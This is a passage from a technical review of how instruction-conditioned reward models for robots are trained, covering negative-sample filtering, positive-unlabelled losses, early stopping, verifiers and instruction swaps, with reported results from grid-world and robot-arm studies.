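Discarding the 75% of pairs that look most like success puts the cut in the right place only when exactly 75% of the pairs are successes. Early in training, it discards about three-quarters of the failures, starting with those that look most like success. Later, if the policy succeeds on more than 75% of the pairs, some successes are kept as negatives. Keeping a larger fraction ρ of the pairs discards fewer failures early on, but successes are mislabelled sooner. With ρ = 50% and 75% successes, half of the kept negatives are mislabelled.

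### What the filter achieved in the grid world

When Bahdanau and colleagues used larger values of ρ, training started faster but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ = 25%, performance stayed stable over the full 500 million. In preliminary experiments they also used every sample as a negative, which clearly kept the model from learning the reward.

At ρ = 25%, the agent followed 99.5% of instructions. The best agent trained on the true reward followed 99.9%, but it was also trained to predict rewards. Without that extra task, it learned more slowly than AGILE. The structure of the reward model's network mirrored the grammar of each instruction. With a general-purpose network that read the instruction as a sequence of tokens, AGILE still reached 97.5%.

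Bahdanau and colleagues had programmed the true reward for this task, so they could also compare the learned reward with it. The model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%, and missed rewards stayed below 3% throughout. False positives were more common early on, at 20 to 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ. They suggest that these early false positives helped by giving the policy something easy to learn first.

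This seems to conflict with the finding by Huang and colleagues that false positives harm a learning agent more than missed rewards do. A likely reason for the difference is that AGILE's early false positives were temporary, because the reward model kept training as the policy learned.

The agent reached roughly 60% success with 8,000 finished grids, about eight per instruction, but needed about 130,000, or 131 per instruction, for its best performance. The examples taught something general, since success on instructions held out of training matched success on the rest. The reward model also remained usable after training. When the researchers made red squares immovable, success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98% to 52%, and training the policy further on the frozen reward model brought it back to 69.3%.

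A second task, GridLU-Arrangements, came closer to the situation AGILE was meant for. Its 36 instructions ask for shapes such as a circle or a snake, which the agent can build in about 390 million ways, and the researchers wrote no reward function for it. They trained on 100,000 finished examples and judged 200 final grids by eye. The agent succeeded in 58% of them. Its success rate was 92% when the grid held only the four blocks it needed and 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way. The researchers picked the best of ten training runs by how much modelled reward the policy earned, the only automatic measure they had. That choice could favour a run in which the policy had found a way to earn reward without finishing the task.

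AGILE did much worse in Fu and colleagues' simulated houses. With ρ = 25%, it solved 18.0% of the training tasks, including 40.9% of the navigation tasks and none of the pick-and-place tasks. The classifier with the exact solver reached 66.9%, but AGILE had to learn by trial and error, and in the same houses even the model fitted to the true reward failed when trained that way. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to the solver, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the filter works.

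### When the filter protects a mistake

The filter ranks pairs by the scores of the reward model it is supposed to correct. Suppose the drawer robot's reward model gives 0.9 to an open top drawer when the instruction is "open the middle drawer". The policy learns to open the top drawer, and 300 of the 512 pairs in a batch now show it. If nothing else scores higher, all 300 are among the 384 pairs that the filter discards, although each would have added 2.30 to the loss and pushed the score down.

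A gap does the most harm here because the policy is trained toward whatever scores highest, and that includes failures that exploit the reward model. With ρ = 25%, the wrong drawer is not used as a negative as long as it and everything that scores above it make up less than three-quarters of the samples. Its score may still fall, since the network shares its weights across all examples and the remaining negatives may include similar-looking failures, but no example in the batch directly teaches the model that this outcome is wrong.

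GridLU shows little sign of the problem at ρ = 25%, where accuracy is 99.5%. But GridLU is an easy test, because the whole grid is visible in a clean picture and each instruction has more than a hundred positives. The failures that Xu and Denil saw in simulated robots, such as hiding the blocks from the camera, depend on features that GridLU lacks.

The ranking also pools all instructions. If the policy is excellent at "open the top drawer" and its successes score 0.95, they make up most of the discarded attempts. An occasional success at a harder instruction, scored at 0.6, may then stay in the batch as a negative. The model would learn to score that instruction even lower, and the policy would get less reward for succeeding at it. Ranking within each instruction would avoid this if the buffer holds enough attempts at each one, but it would also discard the same share of attempts at instructions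 where the policy always fails.

Bahdanau and colleagues warn that a small ρ may remove the most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning ρ for each task. In GridLU-Relations they could tune it by checking the policy against a programmed reward. Someone who trains a reward model because no programmed reward exists would have to judge rollouts by hand for each value of ρ they try.

One way to make this less circular is to rank attempts by something other than the model's own score. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) does this for the related problem of inferring which states a demonstrator was avoiding. It measures how far the policy's states lie from the demonstrated ones and uses as negatives only the policy states it identifies as reliably forbidden.

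This test can catch the classifier's mistakes even when the classifier is confident. But a distance rule would make its own errors if applied to rewards. A robot that opens the correct drawer with a grasp no demonstrator used is far from every demonstration, and an open top drawer may look very close to an open middle one.

### Treating rollouts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil start from the observation that a rollout has no label until someone checks it. They treat the policy's attempts as a mixture of successes and failures in unknown order, which makes reward learning a case of positive-unlabelled learning, the problem of training a classifier from known positives and a mixed pile. If a share η of the pile consists of successes, and these resemble the demonstrations, then any average over the pile splits into two parts:

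$$\mathbb{E}_{U}[\ell] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{N}[\ell]$$

*U* is the unlabelled pile, *P* the positives and *N* the true failures. The ordinary loss needs the average of −log(1 − *D*) over true failures, which nobody has. But rearranging the equation gives it as the average over the pile minus η times the average over the demonstrations. Substituting that into the weighted two-class loss gives

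$$L_{PU} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log D] + \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log(1-D)]$$

The last term refunds the penalty that the middle term wrongly charges for the successes in the pile.

With a large network, the refund can exceed the charge. Suppose the average of −log(1 − *D*) is 0.4 over a batch of rollouts and 1.2 over the demonstrations. With η = 0.5, the estimated loss on true failures is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is impossible, since no failure can have a negative loss. The network has overfitted, and it could keep lowering the total by pushing the demonstrations' scores ever closer to 1. Xu and Denil therefore adopt a non-negative version, which replaces the last two terms with

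$$\max\big(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log(1-D)]\big)$$

where β is a small allowance for noise between batches. (Their general formula has the terms in this order. The logarithmic version printed directly below it swaps the expert's and the policy's averages, so a builder should copy the general one.)

Minimising the uncorrected loss for each pair separately gives a success the score η/*p* when η is at most *p*, the true share of successes in the buffer. When η is larger than *p*, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1. The table compares this with labelling every rollout negative.

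| True share of successes *p* | All rollouts negative | Unlabelled, η fixed at 0.5 | Unlabelled, η equal to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

If η were correct at every stage, the score for success would never fall. Xu and Denil fix η at 0.5, so the score falls once successes make up more than half the buffer, and by the end it is no better than with the plain method. They acknowledge that η should rise as the policy improves, but leave a schedule or a running estimate to future work. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* also sets η to 0.5 throughout, but its unlabelled data is fixed, so the true value doesn't change during training.

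In practice, the fixed value worked well on Xu and Denil's three simulated tasks. On a standard walking task, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, where a robot arm must pick up a banana-shaped object, the unlabelled method also came close to the expert and learned faster than the standard adversarial method. On stacking one cube on another, the standard discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the unlabelled method finished well ahead of it, though below the best possible performance. The standard method already had strong data augmentation, so the comparison was fair.

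A buffer also keeps failures from earlier in training, which may be why an η of 0.5 suited these tasks. In tests on the lifting task, low values made the discriminator classify everything as a failure, and high values made it classify everything as a success.

They also tracked the share of states the discriminator classified as successes. Under the standard method, the share stayed high for the demonstrations used in training but fell for held-out demonstrations, so the discriminator was recognising particular recordings. Under the unlabelled method, the share stayed at 100% for both. Anyone training on rollouts can easily run this comparison, because it needs only a few held-out demonstrations.

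The paper also reports that, by the end of training, the discriminator classified about half the policy's states as successes, in line with η = 0.5. This result is less informative than it looks, because the loss itself pushes the discriminator towards that proportion. The paper notes that which examples are classified as positive depends on the network's own tendencies. A network that learns to detect an open drawer more easily than it learns to use the instruction could reach the proportion by counting states where the wrong drawer is open.

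Xu and Denil's tasks had no instructions. Instructions add a difficulty because a policy may succeed at 95% of its attempts on one and 50% on another. If η, the assumed success rate, is set to 0.5 for both, the ideal scores for equally good behaviour are 0.53 and 1, so the policy gets less reward on the instruction it does better on. A separate η for each instruction would fix this, and judging a sample of rollouts by hand would provide the estimates. Any definite failures found this way could also be used in training, with a loss that Xu and Denil derive but do not test, which combines positives, known failures and unlabelled rollouts.

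The same loss was also applied to the other problem, a reward model that the policy had learned to fool. The states on which the reward model trained are the positives, the policy's states are the unlabelled data, and the discriminator estimates whether the reward model's score is reliable. The policy receives that score only where the discriminator's output exceeds 0.5, and no reward elsewhere. This method reached optimal performance on the stacking task. A version that treated the policy's states as plain negatives improved at first, then levelled off and got worse.

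### Ending episodes before successes accumulate

Another remedy reduces the number of successes that reach the buffer. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) use actor early stopping, which ends an episode shortly after the agent starts doing well, so that successful states remain rare among the negatives and common among the positives. The episode ends once the discriminator's score has been above its running median for that episode for ten steps in a row.

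In the simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts 200 steps. Suppose the robot lifts the block at step 40 and holds it, and its score first rises above the median at that step. Without early stopping, 161 of the 200 states, about 80%, are successes mislabelled as negatives. With early stopping, the episode ends at step 49, and ten of its 49 states, about 20%, are mislabelled.

The rule compares a score with others from the same episode, so it still works when the discriminator's scores drift up or down overall. It also handles exploits differently from AGILE's filter. If the policy opens the wrong drawer, the episode ends early too, but the ten high-scoring states that triggered the stop stay in the buffer as negatives, so the model gets some correction in every such episode.

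Żołna and Reed's group compared three stopping rules on lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it. The rule that used the true reward instead of the discriminator's score was clearly the best. The median rule reached human performance on all three tasks. Stopping after 50 steps could work well, but no fixed number of steps suited every task.

Adding two irrelevant blocks to the lifting task cut the agent's best reward from about 165 out of a possible 200 to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations, so it could tell a rollout from a demonstration by the first frame. Early stopping can't help, because the clue is there before the agent has done anything.

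In the first ten frames, neither the expert nor the agent has made much progress, so a discriminator that can tell them apart must be relying on something irrelevant. Whenever its accuracy on those frames is at or above one half, their solution reverses the training objective there, which makes the discriminator unlearn the irrelevant clue. With this addition, the agent's best reward on the cluttered task was about 180.

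Early stopping works better for a reward model that scores single states than for one that scores whole trajectories, because a shortened trajectory that ends in success is still a success with a negative label. In a 2020 grid-world study that scored whole trajectories, Żołna and colleagues instead let the policy end its own episodes with a "done" action, which they had added to the end of every demonstration. With their own remedies for mislabelled successes, they reached 99.7% on a task of walking to a named object, compared with 63.8% when every episode ran to the time limit. On a task of putting one object next to another, the figures were 99.6% and 15.9%. They credit the gain to fitting more episodes into the same amount of experience. Letting the policy end its episodes would not by itself remove any successes from the negatives.

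### Asking a person or another model

The most direct remedy is to find out whether each attempt succeeded. A programmed success check can do this in a simulator, but a person has to do it for a real drawer. Żołna and colleagues used the simulator's check in the same study to measure how much damage mislabelled successes cause.

Checking every attempt takes a lot of a person's time, so it matters which ones they see. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* describes a procedure that regularly shows a person the highest-scoring state so far, which they label as a success or failure. The labeled state is added to the training set, and the classifier trains on it before the policy continues. AGILE would discard these same states. If a state with the top drawer open scores 0.9 for "open the middle drawer", it is among the first the person sees, and labeling it a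 failure makes it a negative example.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can inspect the attempts at much lower cost. *VLAW* (2026), a method that improves a robot policy and a learned simulator together, uses one to label rollouts as successes or failures. It fine-tunes a small general-purpose model and gives it 16 frames from each trajectory. When asked directly for a yes or no, the model accepted too many failures. *VLAW* therefore counts a rollout as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled trajectories, this threshold greatly reduced the number of false positives. That sample is enough to show that the direct question was too lenient, but hardly enough to measure the remaining error rate.

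*TOPReward* (2026) reports a larger test on 279 recorded attempts, 129 of them failures. It measures AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. A pretrained 32-billion-parameter model with no training on success labels reached 0.965, while Robometer's trained success output reached 0.930. However, the better labels led to little improvement in robot performance. When the researchers used the scores to weight training examples for a real arm, it scored 3 out of 10 at putting a toy car in a box and 2.33 at stacking cubes, compared with 2 and 1 after unweighted training. With ten trials per task, differences of this size could easily be chance.

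Even if a verifier is right most of the time, the share of its negatives that are mislabelled grows as the policy improves. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures. When the policy succeeds half the time, the verifier rejects successes in 5% of all rollouts and failures in 45%, so one negative in ten is mislabelled. When the policy succeeds 90% of the time, rejected successes and rejected failures each make up 9% of all rollouts, so half the negatives are mislabelled, the same proportion as in the last row of the table for AGILE's filter.

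The best threshold also depends on what the labels are for. *VLAW* needs reliable successes to train its policy, so a strict test for success makes sense. Using the same test to collect negatives would mislabel some successes as failures, such as one that the model rates at 0.7. A builder who needs both kinds of label could accept successes above 0.8 and failures below, say, 0.2, and leave out everything in between. The doubtful cases are often the near-misses that would teach the reward model most, so they are the ones worth having a person check.

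A separate verifier also avoids the circularity of AGILE's filter, as long as it makes different mistakes from the reward model. It may not if both started from similar pretrained models. Robometer's success test classified most of Luo and colleagues' wrong-drawer rollouts as successes, so using it to clean the negatives for a new drawer reward model would remove most of the examples needed to train it.

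Recent work on robot learning and control still uses positive-unlabelled learning, mostly for purposes other than scoring instructions. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the non-negative loss to train goal-reaching policies from a fixed dataset, and warns that counting unlabelled examples as failures introduces the same bias. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) cites Xu and Denil's reward and uses a positive-unlabelled module to learn skills from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of general ones that are easier to collect.

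Recent instruction-conditioned reward systems for real robots tend to use vision-language models rather than adversarial training. *VLAW* uses one to label its rollouts, and *TOPReward* takes its score from a pretrained model without any reward training. Lee and colleagues make their added negatives from successful demonstrations, so no policy successes can be mislabeled as failures. But their reward model then trains without any examples of what the new policy does, and a policy that finds a high-scoring mistake can keep making it until someone adds that mistake to the training data.

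## Swapping the instruction on a real trajectory

Swapping instructions produces negatives without waiting for a policy to fail or having anyone judge an attempt. A builder takes a trajectory from a dataset with *K* distinct instructions, pairs it with one drawn from the other *K* − 1, and labels the new pair negative. For example, a video of the middle drawer opening might be paired with "put the mug on the shelf". The original pair remains a positive, and drawing a new replacement each time the video is sampled pairs it with many instructions it doesn't satisfy.

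Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, swapped descriptions of human play in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Crowd workers described three-second clips, and a network learned to judge whether a description fitted the actions in a clip. To make a negative, the researchers replaced a clip's description with one drawn uniformly from the dataset, excluding only the original text.

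An expert swap attaches a wrong instruction to a demonstration, and a policy swap attaches one to a finished rollout from the policy in training. If the policy was told to open the middle drawer and did, the rollout becomes a correctly labeled negative for some other instruction. The builder doesn't need to know whether the rollout succeeded, which was unknown when rollouts kept their original instructions.

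### Testing swaps in a grid world

Żołna and colleagues proposed both kinds of swap under the name Fake Conditioning. They tested them in the grid world from *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), where the agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and a programmed bot supplies the demonstrations. GoToRedBall, the easiest of the four levels they used, always gives the same instruction. GoToLocal asks the agent to go to one of several objects and has 18 instructions, which combine six colours with three types of object (Farama Foundation, *Go To Local*). PickupLoc adds positions relative to where the agent started. PutNextLocal gives instructions like "put the green ball next to the red key".

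The finished scene in PutNextLocal looks the same whether the agent carried the ball to the key or the key to the ball, but only one of these follows the instruction. The discriminator therefore needs memory. Żołna and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads the observations and actions one step at a time and scores the whole trajectory at the end. The policy receives its reward once, when it ends the episode.

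The largest demonstration set for each level has just enough demonstrations for plain imitation, which trains a network to copy the demonstrator's actions, to exceed 99% success. Among the three multi-instruction levels, GoToLocal needed 125,000 demonstrations, PutNextLocal 250,000 and PickupLoc 354,000, according to the paper. The last two figures may be swapped, because Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had found PutNextLocal more demanding than PickupLoc. Żołna and colleagues also used sets 8 and 64 times smaller. The smallest GoToLocal set has about 1,950 demonstrations, or 108 per instruction.

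Before testing the swaps, they measured how much harm successes mislabelled as negatives do. Their diagnostic, Oracle Filtering, uses the simulator's true reward to find the policy's successful rollouts and remove them from the negatives. The policy never receives the true reward, so any improvement comes from cleaner negatives. The table gives success rates with the smallest demonstration sets.

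| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| Baseline: all rollouts negative | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Diagnostic: successful rollouts deleted | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Policy swaps plus a detector of unfinished attempts | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

On GoToLocal, deleting the successes raised the policy's success rate from 52.3% to 99.5%. The baseline did worse there than plain imitation, which uses no reward. Much of the gap disappears with more demonstrations, and the baseline reached 98.7% with the full set. It also reached 99.4% on GoToRedBall. Żołna and colleagues call a level solved at 99%, but they write that the baseline solved none of the four levels.

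Something besides mislabelled successes also caused difficulty on PutNextLocal, where the diagnostic reached 66.7% with the smallest set and 97.4% with the full one. The paper doesn't explain the shortfall, but one possible cause is that deleting successes leaves fewer negatives as the policy improves, whereas swapping uses every rollout. Policy swaps with the detector reached 98.2% without access to the true reward.

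Instructions can't be swapped in a task that has only one, so for GoToRedBall, Żołna and colleagues trained the agent on the 18 instructions of GoToLocal and tested it only on going to the red ball. With the smallest set of demonstrations, it succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a baseline trained on the same number of red-ball demonstrations.

### Expert swaps and policy swaps

The Done Detector identifies unfinished attempts by learning to tell complete demonstrations from shortened ones. When Żołna and colleagues add it, they average its reward with the reward from the swaps. Their results on PutNextLocal depend heavily on whose trajectories they use for the swaps and whether they include the detector.

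| Negatives | 1/64 of the demonstrations | 1/8 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with their own instructions (baseline) | 26.9% | 80.8% | 94.9% |
| Expert swaps | 91.0% | 97.9% | 53.1% |
| Expert swaps plus detector | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Policy swaps | 91.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Policy swaps plus detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

With the full set, expert swaps alone ended at 53.1%, far below the baseline. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited a reward model that had never trained on the policy's behaviour. They don't describe what the policy did. As with the shuffled drawer demonstrations, every training trajectory is finished, so the discriminator can recognise a match as soon as the agent picks up the green ball and walks to the red key. A policy that stopped beside the key, still holding the ball, could earn a high reward.

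Adding the detector restored success to 99.6%, although the detector doesn't train on rollouts either. This suggests that the exploited errors were mostly unfinished attempts. Consistent with this, when Żołna and colleagues trained the baseline on partial trajectories too, with unfinished demonstrations among the positives, its success on PutNextLocal fell from 94.9% to 85.0%.

The collapse to 53.1% probably overstates how badly expert swaps usually do. Each figure averages three training runs, so two poor runs could account for it, and the smaller sets had no similar drop. Still, expert swaps alone did worse than the baseline in three of the nine combinations of level and set size. Policy swaps alone never fell below 89.5%. Their negatives pair whatever the policy does, including stopping early, with many different instructions.

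With policy swaps, all the positives come from the demonstrator and all the negatives from the policy, so a discriminator could separate them by style without using the instruction. Expert swaps prevent this because each video appears in both classes. In BabyAI, the policy can learn to move much like the bot, so the style difference fades. On a physical robot, a trained policy may never move quite like a person operating it, so the advantage of policy swaps in this experiment may not carry over.

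Combining both kinds of swap did not help further. Adding the discriminator that sees a blank instruction often made results worse, because its negatives are rollouts, which again include the policy's successes. With the smallest PutNextLocal set, adding it lowered the result for policy swaps from 91.4% to 59.4%.

Expert swaps and the detector do have a practical advantage, since both allow training before any policy exists. A builder can stop training when accuracy on held-out demonstrations stops improving, then reuse the finished model on other policies. Robot reward models trained once on a large collection of videos work this way, so the weakness of expert swaps matters most for them.

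### What the first frame gives away

A random replacement instruction often names an object that isn't in the room. Suppose a GoToLocal room holds eight objects, no two alike, and the agent goes to the yellow key. Ten of the 17 other instructions name a missing object, so the discriminator can reject 59% of the swaps without using the agent's actions.

A discriminator can lower its loss by checking only whether the named object is in the room. The object is present in every positive and in 7/17 of the negatives, so the best score is 1/(1 + 7/17), or 0.71, when the object is present and 0 when it is absent. These scores give a loss of 0.85, compared with 1.39 for guessing. But when the policy trains, its instruction always names an object in the room, so everything it does scores 0.71 and it learns nothing.

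The seven swaps that fit the room still push the discriminator to look at the behaviour, since only that can lower the loss further, but the push is weaker when there are fewer of them. PutNextLocal instructions name two objects, and 18 kinds of object give 306 ordered pairs. In a room with the same eight objects, only 55 of the 305 alternatives name two that are present, so the discriminator can reject the other 82% without looking at the behaviour. Żołna and colleagues identify this problem and offer the Done Detector partly as a remedy, but they don't test swaps restricted to the objects in the room.

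In a large pool of robot data, almost every swap may be uninformative. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws its training data, about 3.1 million video segments, from ten collections. If a builder draws replacement instructions uniformly from such a pool, about three-quarters of them come from a different collection than the video, probably with another kitchen, robot or camera angle. One of the ten collections has 1,542 episodes and a single instruction, so every swap for its videos must come from another collection. A model could reject most of these cross-collection pairs by recognising the room.

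Robot policies take similar shortcuts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) kept the starting scene fixed and gave a pretrained robot policy the instruction for another task that was possible there. The policy ignored the new instruction when the object layout had predicted the task during training.

To avoid the giveaway, a builder can choose only replacement instructions that are possible in the scene. In a simulator, the objects in the room are known, so a short program can keep the instructions whose objects are all present. For recorded robot data, the simplest rule is to take the replacement from another episode in the same scene. This works best with data like LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks with ten goals in one scene.

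*Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the instruction with a description of a different section of the same trajectory, so the surroundings usually match. The two sections should be far enough apart that the replacement isn't also true of the original section, as it might be with overlapping clips like those of Goyal and colleagues.

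A builder can also check for leaks by training a small classifier to tell original instructions from replacements using only the first frame and the instruction. If the demonstrations cover the objects in each room evenly and the replacements come evenly from the same objects, the classifier should do no better than chance. Accuracy above chance measures how much the reward model could learn without seeing any behaviour.

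### Replacements that are still true

A different instruction is not always a wrong one. An agent that has gone to the yellow key has also satisfied "go to a key", so that swap is a mislabelled success. If *m* of the *K* − 1 candidates are true of the trajectory, and the builder draws uniformly, the share of mislabelled successes is

$$f = \frac{m}{K-1}$$

The earlier calculation for rollouts, where a share *p* of the negatives were successes, also applies here with *f* in place of *p*, so the ideal score for a success is 1/(1 + *f*).

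Swapping among the 18 instructions of GoToLocal never produces a false negative, because each names a different combination of colour and type. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' full grammar also allows "a" in place of "the" and makes the colour optional. For the three movable types of object, without phrases about position, this gives 42 "go to" instructions. If a trajectory satisfies "go to the yellow key", three of the other 41 are also true of it: "go to a yellow key", "go to the key" and "go to a key". The contamination is therefore 3/41, or 7.3%, and a success scores 0.93.

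Restricting swaps to instructions that are possible in the scene makes this worse. In the room with eight different objects and all three types present, 22 of the 42 instructions are possible. The three true alternatives are always among them, so the contamination rises to 3/21, or 14.3%, and the score falls to 0.88. A builder who removes the giveaway therefore needs a better filter for true replacements than one who draws from all 42 instructions.

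Swapping instructions on policy rollouts adds another source of contamination. If the policy is told to go to the yellow key but goes to the red ball, the replacement instruction "go to the red ball" matches what it did. With 17 candidates, this happens in at most one in 17 failed attempts. As the policy improves, this becomes rarer, whereas contamination grows if rollouts keep their own instructions.

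Comparing the text of two instructions catches only identical wording, so a better filter compares their parts. To build a test of robot policies, *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) splits each instruction into an action, an object, a relation, a target and an attribute. A paraphrase changes none of the five, while a contrast changes exactly one. For swaps, this rule would reject any replacement whose parts all match the original. It should also reject a replacement that leaves a part blank and matches on the rest, as "go to a key" does.

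Every trajectory for "go to the yellow key" also satisfies "go to a key", but a trajectory for "go to a key" may have ended at a blue key and so not satisfy "go to the yellow key". Discarding swaps because their wording is similar would be a mistake, since "go to the red key" differs from "go to the yellow key" by one word and is among the most useful negatives. AGILE's filter has a related flaw, because the highest-scoring swaps it discards would include both instructions that are true of the trajectory and false ones that are useful because they are so close to the original.

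Filtering the instruction text cannot catch tasks that a video shows but its original instruction omits. *DecisionNCE* (2024) gives the example of a kitchen video labelled "take spoon" in which the person also closes a drawer. If the replacement instruction is "close drawer", the pair is a success mislabelled as a negative, even though the two instructions share no meaning. Mislabelling can also occur when the model scores a single state, because a state in which the top drawer was shut all along satisfies "close the top drawer".

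Finding these cases requires a person or a model to watch the video. For *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), people labelled each of 101,789 demonstrations for all six tasks in the dataset, so every negative from another task had been checked. That took more than 600,000 labels for six tasks, and the approach could not extend to thousands of instructions. The study also tested a simpler per-frame classifier, which counts an episode as a success only if the first frame looks like a failure and the last looks like a success. The same rule would withhold the reward for closing a drawer that was already shut at the start.

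### Swaps on crowd-labelled robot data

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) used swapped instructions with a physical robot arm. Its method, LOReL, started from 3,000 episodes recorded in another project, where a robot learned by trial and error at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. Many of the episodes achieved little. Crowd workers watched each one and wrote a command for what the robot had actually done, so an episode in which the robot reached for a marker but failed to grasp it became a positive example of "reach to the marker".

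The reward model is a classifier that takes the first image, the current image and the instruction, and estimates whether the change between the images satisfies the instruction. A planner then predicts the outcomes of many possible action sequences and picks the sequence with the highest score. The classifier trained on two kinds of negatives. One kind swapped the instruction, pairing the first and last images of an episode with an instruction from a different one. The other kept the instruction but reversed the two images, so that "open the left drawer" was paired with images of a drawer closing.

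| Training data | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of negative | 56% | 66% |
| Without swaps | 27% | Not tested |
| Without reversed images | 55% | 36% |

Nair and colleagues attribute the difference between the two robots to their scenes. The simulated table always held the same drawer, tap and mugs, so the classifier could never reject a swapped instruction for naming an absent object, and the reversed images added almost nothing. The physical desk changed between episodes, and with only about 1,600 episodes the classifier could overfit to the objects in view. A reversed pair contains the same objects as the original, so the classifier can't use them to tell the two apart. Without reversed images, success at opening the left drawer fell from 90% to 30%, while success on the two tasks that only required reaching did not change. These figures are rough, with ten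 trials per task, but the pattern is plausible.

The researchers arrived at the 1,600 episodes by removing those in which annotators saw the robot do nothing or could not tell what it was doing. When they left these in, average success fell from 66% to 26%. They suggest that idle episodes then made up too many of the negatives, which made it harder to learn how one instruction differs from another.

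Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their negatives were mislabelled, since two texts can describe the same task. Their published counts allow a rough estimate of how many. "Open the left drawer" appears 140 times and "open left drawer" 101 times. If each of the 1,600 episodes kept both its annotations, 3,060 annotations differ from "open the left drawer", and 101 of them, or 3.3%, certainly describe the same task. "Open the drawer" and "open drawer" appear another 86 times. If these split between left and right in the same proportion as the labels that name a side, the total is about 5%. Rarer phrasings would raise it further, but 5% lowers the ideal score for a success only to 0.95, which fits the researchers' view that the classifier could tolerate the noise.

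The simulated data may have been noisier. A program wrote its instructions by listing every object that had moved, in random order, joined by "and". An episode labelled "close drawer and move black mug right" satisfies "close drawer", but because the texts differ, the rule as described could use it as a negative for "close drawer". The six test instructions each named a single change, so they were the most exposed to this error. Even so, removing the swaps cut success by half.

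### Swaps in recent robot reward models

Recent systems mostly predict progress instead of a yes or no, and they train on swaps by setting the target to zero. The loss in *ReWiND* (2025) is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(o_{1:t}, c) - t/T\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, c)^2$$

where the left sum uses the video that matches the instruction *c* and the right sum uses an unrelated one. With this loss, too, a share *f* of true replacements pulls the best score at the end of a successful video down to 1/(1 + *f*). In Robometer, Liang and colleagues show the model two videos of different tasks with the instruction for one of them. They train the model to prefer the matching video and give the other a progress target of zero throughout.

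A label of zero may be too low for a video that completes half of the substituted task. Huang and colleagues avoid that label in RynnValue, which predicts how many seconds remain until the task is finished. They swap the instruction on 10% of training samples and train the model to write that the video does not match the instruction and the task did not succeed. They turn off the loss on the time remaining for these samples because nobody knows how long the robot would need to carry out an instruction it wasn't following. The swaps therefore don't directly teach the time estimate to respond to a wrong instruction, so a policy rewarded through that estimate alone may gain less from them than one that also uses the written judgment.

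Huang and colleagues then scored every instruction in a test set against every trajectory. RynnValue separated the matching pairs from the rest by a normalised margin of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier model. The team did not train a version with only the swaps removed, so it's unclear how much the swaps contributed. The test also has the same weakness as random swaps, since a model can pass much of it by telling apart tasks that involve different objects.

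Random swaps can fail to teach a reward model to tell similar objects apart, as Robometer's scores on drawer tasks show. Luo and colleagues rescored the same 3,584 simulated drawer attempts with different instructions. Every score collapsed under an unrelated instruction, so the model had learned to reject the wrong kind of task. But with "open the middle drawer", successes averaged 0.679 and attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.619. The AUROC between the two groups was 0.583, not far above chance. Subtracting the score under a competing instruction lowered it to 0.191. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model would need training data showing the same action on a different object. Random swaps seldom supply such contrasts. Lee and colleagues sought them by having a language model write instructions that nearly fit each video.

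## Near-misses made from successful demonstrations

A randomly swapped instruction usually describes a task with different objects, so a reward model can reject the pair without judging how the attempt went. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) found this problem when choosing how to evaluate their reward model in *Video-Language Critic*. They used videos from a simulated benchmark whose instructions identify an object by colour, shape, size or position, such as "grasp the cyan object". Accuracy at matching instructions to videos did not reliably show whether the model understood the task, because the model could do part of the matching by linking objects in the text to objects in the scene.

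They therefore built 19 harder tests. Each one compares several attempts that start from the same scene but grasp different objects, only one of which is correct. The model passes if it gives the correct attempt the highest score.

Training also needs near-misses, which fit the instruction in all but one respect. A builder can make them from a successful video by cutting it short, playing part of it backwards, or writing a new instruction that it almost satisfies. Only the new instruction can teach a model which drawer is meant in cases like the two-drawer example, because cutting and reversing keep the original instruction.

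### Cutting the video short

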